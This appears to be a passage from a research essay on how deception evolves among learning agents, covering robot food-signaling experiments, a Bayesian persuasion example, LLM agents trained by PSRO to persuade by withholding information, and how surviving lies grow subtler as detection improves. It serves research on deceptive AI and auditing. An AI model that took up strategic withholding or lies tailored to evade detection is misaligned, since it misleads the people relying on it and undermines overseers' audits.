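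Mitri and colleagues explain this by feedback between the robots that signal and those that respond. Hiding food helps a robot only if others follow the light. As they follow it less, a robot loses less by lighting up near food, so the pressure to hide it weakens. By the last ten generations, 62% of robots never lit up near food, but 11% did so more than half the time. The responding robots' learning had therefore reduced the benefit of hiding food without making the signals honest. It also meant that robots helped each other less in finding food.

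A listener can know the speaker's policy, reason correctly and still act on misleading messages. Economists study this in Bayesian persuasion, where a speaker commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Suppose a third of students are strong, and an employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. A professor who wants every student hired recommends all the strong students and a fraction r of the weak ones. The employer is willing to follow the recommendation as long as

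1/3 − (2/3)r ≥ 0,

so r can be as high as 1/2. The professor can therefore get two thirds of students hired, although half of those recommended are weak. The employer ends up no better off than if it had hired nobody. A better listener can't remove these misleading recommendations while the rule stays the same, because it already responds as well as possible.

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied a version of PSRO to Bayesian persuasion problems with language models. Each policy is a prompt that tells the model how to write or interpret messages, so finding a best response means searching for a better prompt. They report that the method reproduces the known solutions to classic problems and finds effective persuasion strategies in dialogues about recommendation letters, court cases and law enforcement. Training against a growing pool of opponents can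 therefore teach a language agent to persuade strategically, including by withholding information, if doing so increases its reward.

Listeners can also get better at catching lies while the remaining lies become harder to detect. Suppose 90 of 100 lies are crude and 10 are subtle, and listeners catch 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Then 18 crude lies and 8 subtle ones succeed, so subtle lies make up 10% of the lies told but 31% of those that succeed. Lying will decline if speakers now do better by being honest. If they copy the lies that worked, they may again tell 100 lies, with a much larger share of subtle ones.

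The attacker–defender experiment by Liu and colleagues shows part of this pattern, although its attacks were not necessarily lies. The attacker succeeded less often as training went on, and its attacks were more varied and less predictable than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. But its only task was to beat the defender, so it had no reason to become cooperative. A contractor could have a reason to cooperate if clients remember who did good work.

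I find the case for listener learning more convincing when the speaker benefits from being believed in future. Listeners can then learn to recognize more kinds of lie by training with varied partners, and honest speakers can benefit from the resulting trust. Without that incentive, training with varied partners may only teach listeners to ignore everyone or teach speakers to tailor their lies to different listeners.

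Researchers could test this by letting the clients in the bidding experiment learn from how their contracts turn out. They could train bidders against the latest client, a pool of past clients, clients trained to catch lies, or a varied population, with and without a reputation that carries over between contracts. They would then freeze the bidders and train new clients against them. An auditor with access to the private profiles would still have to count the false claims, because clients might detect fewer of them either because the bidders had become more honest or because they had become better at lying.
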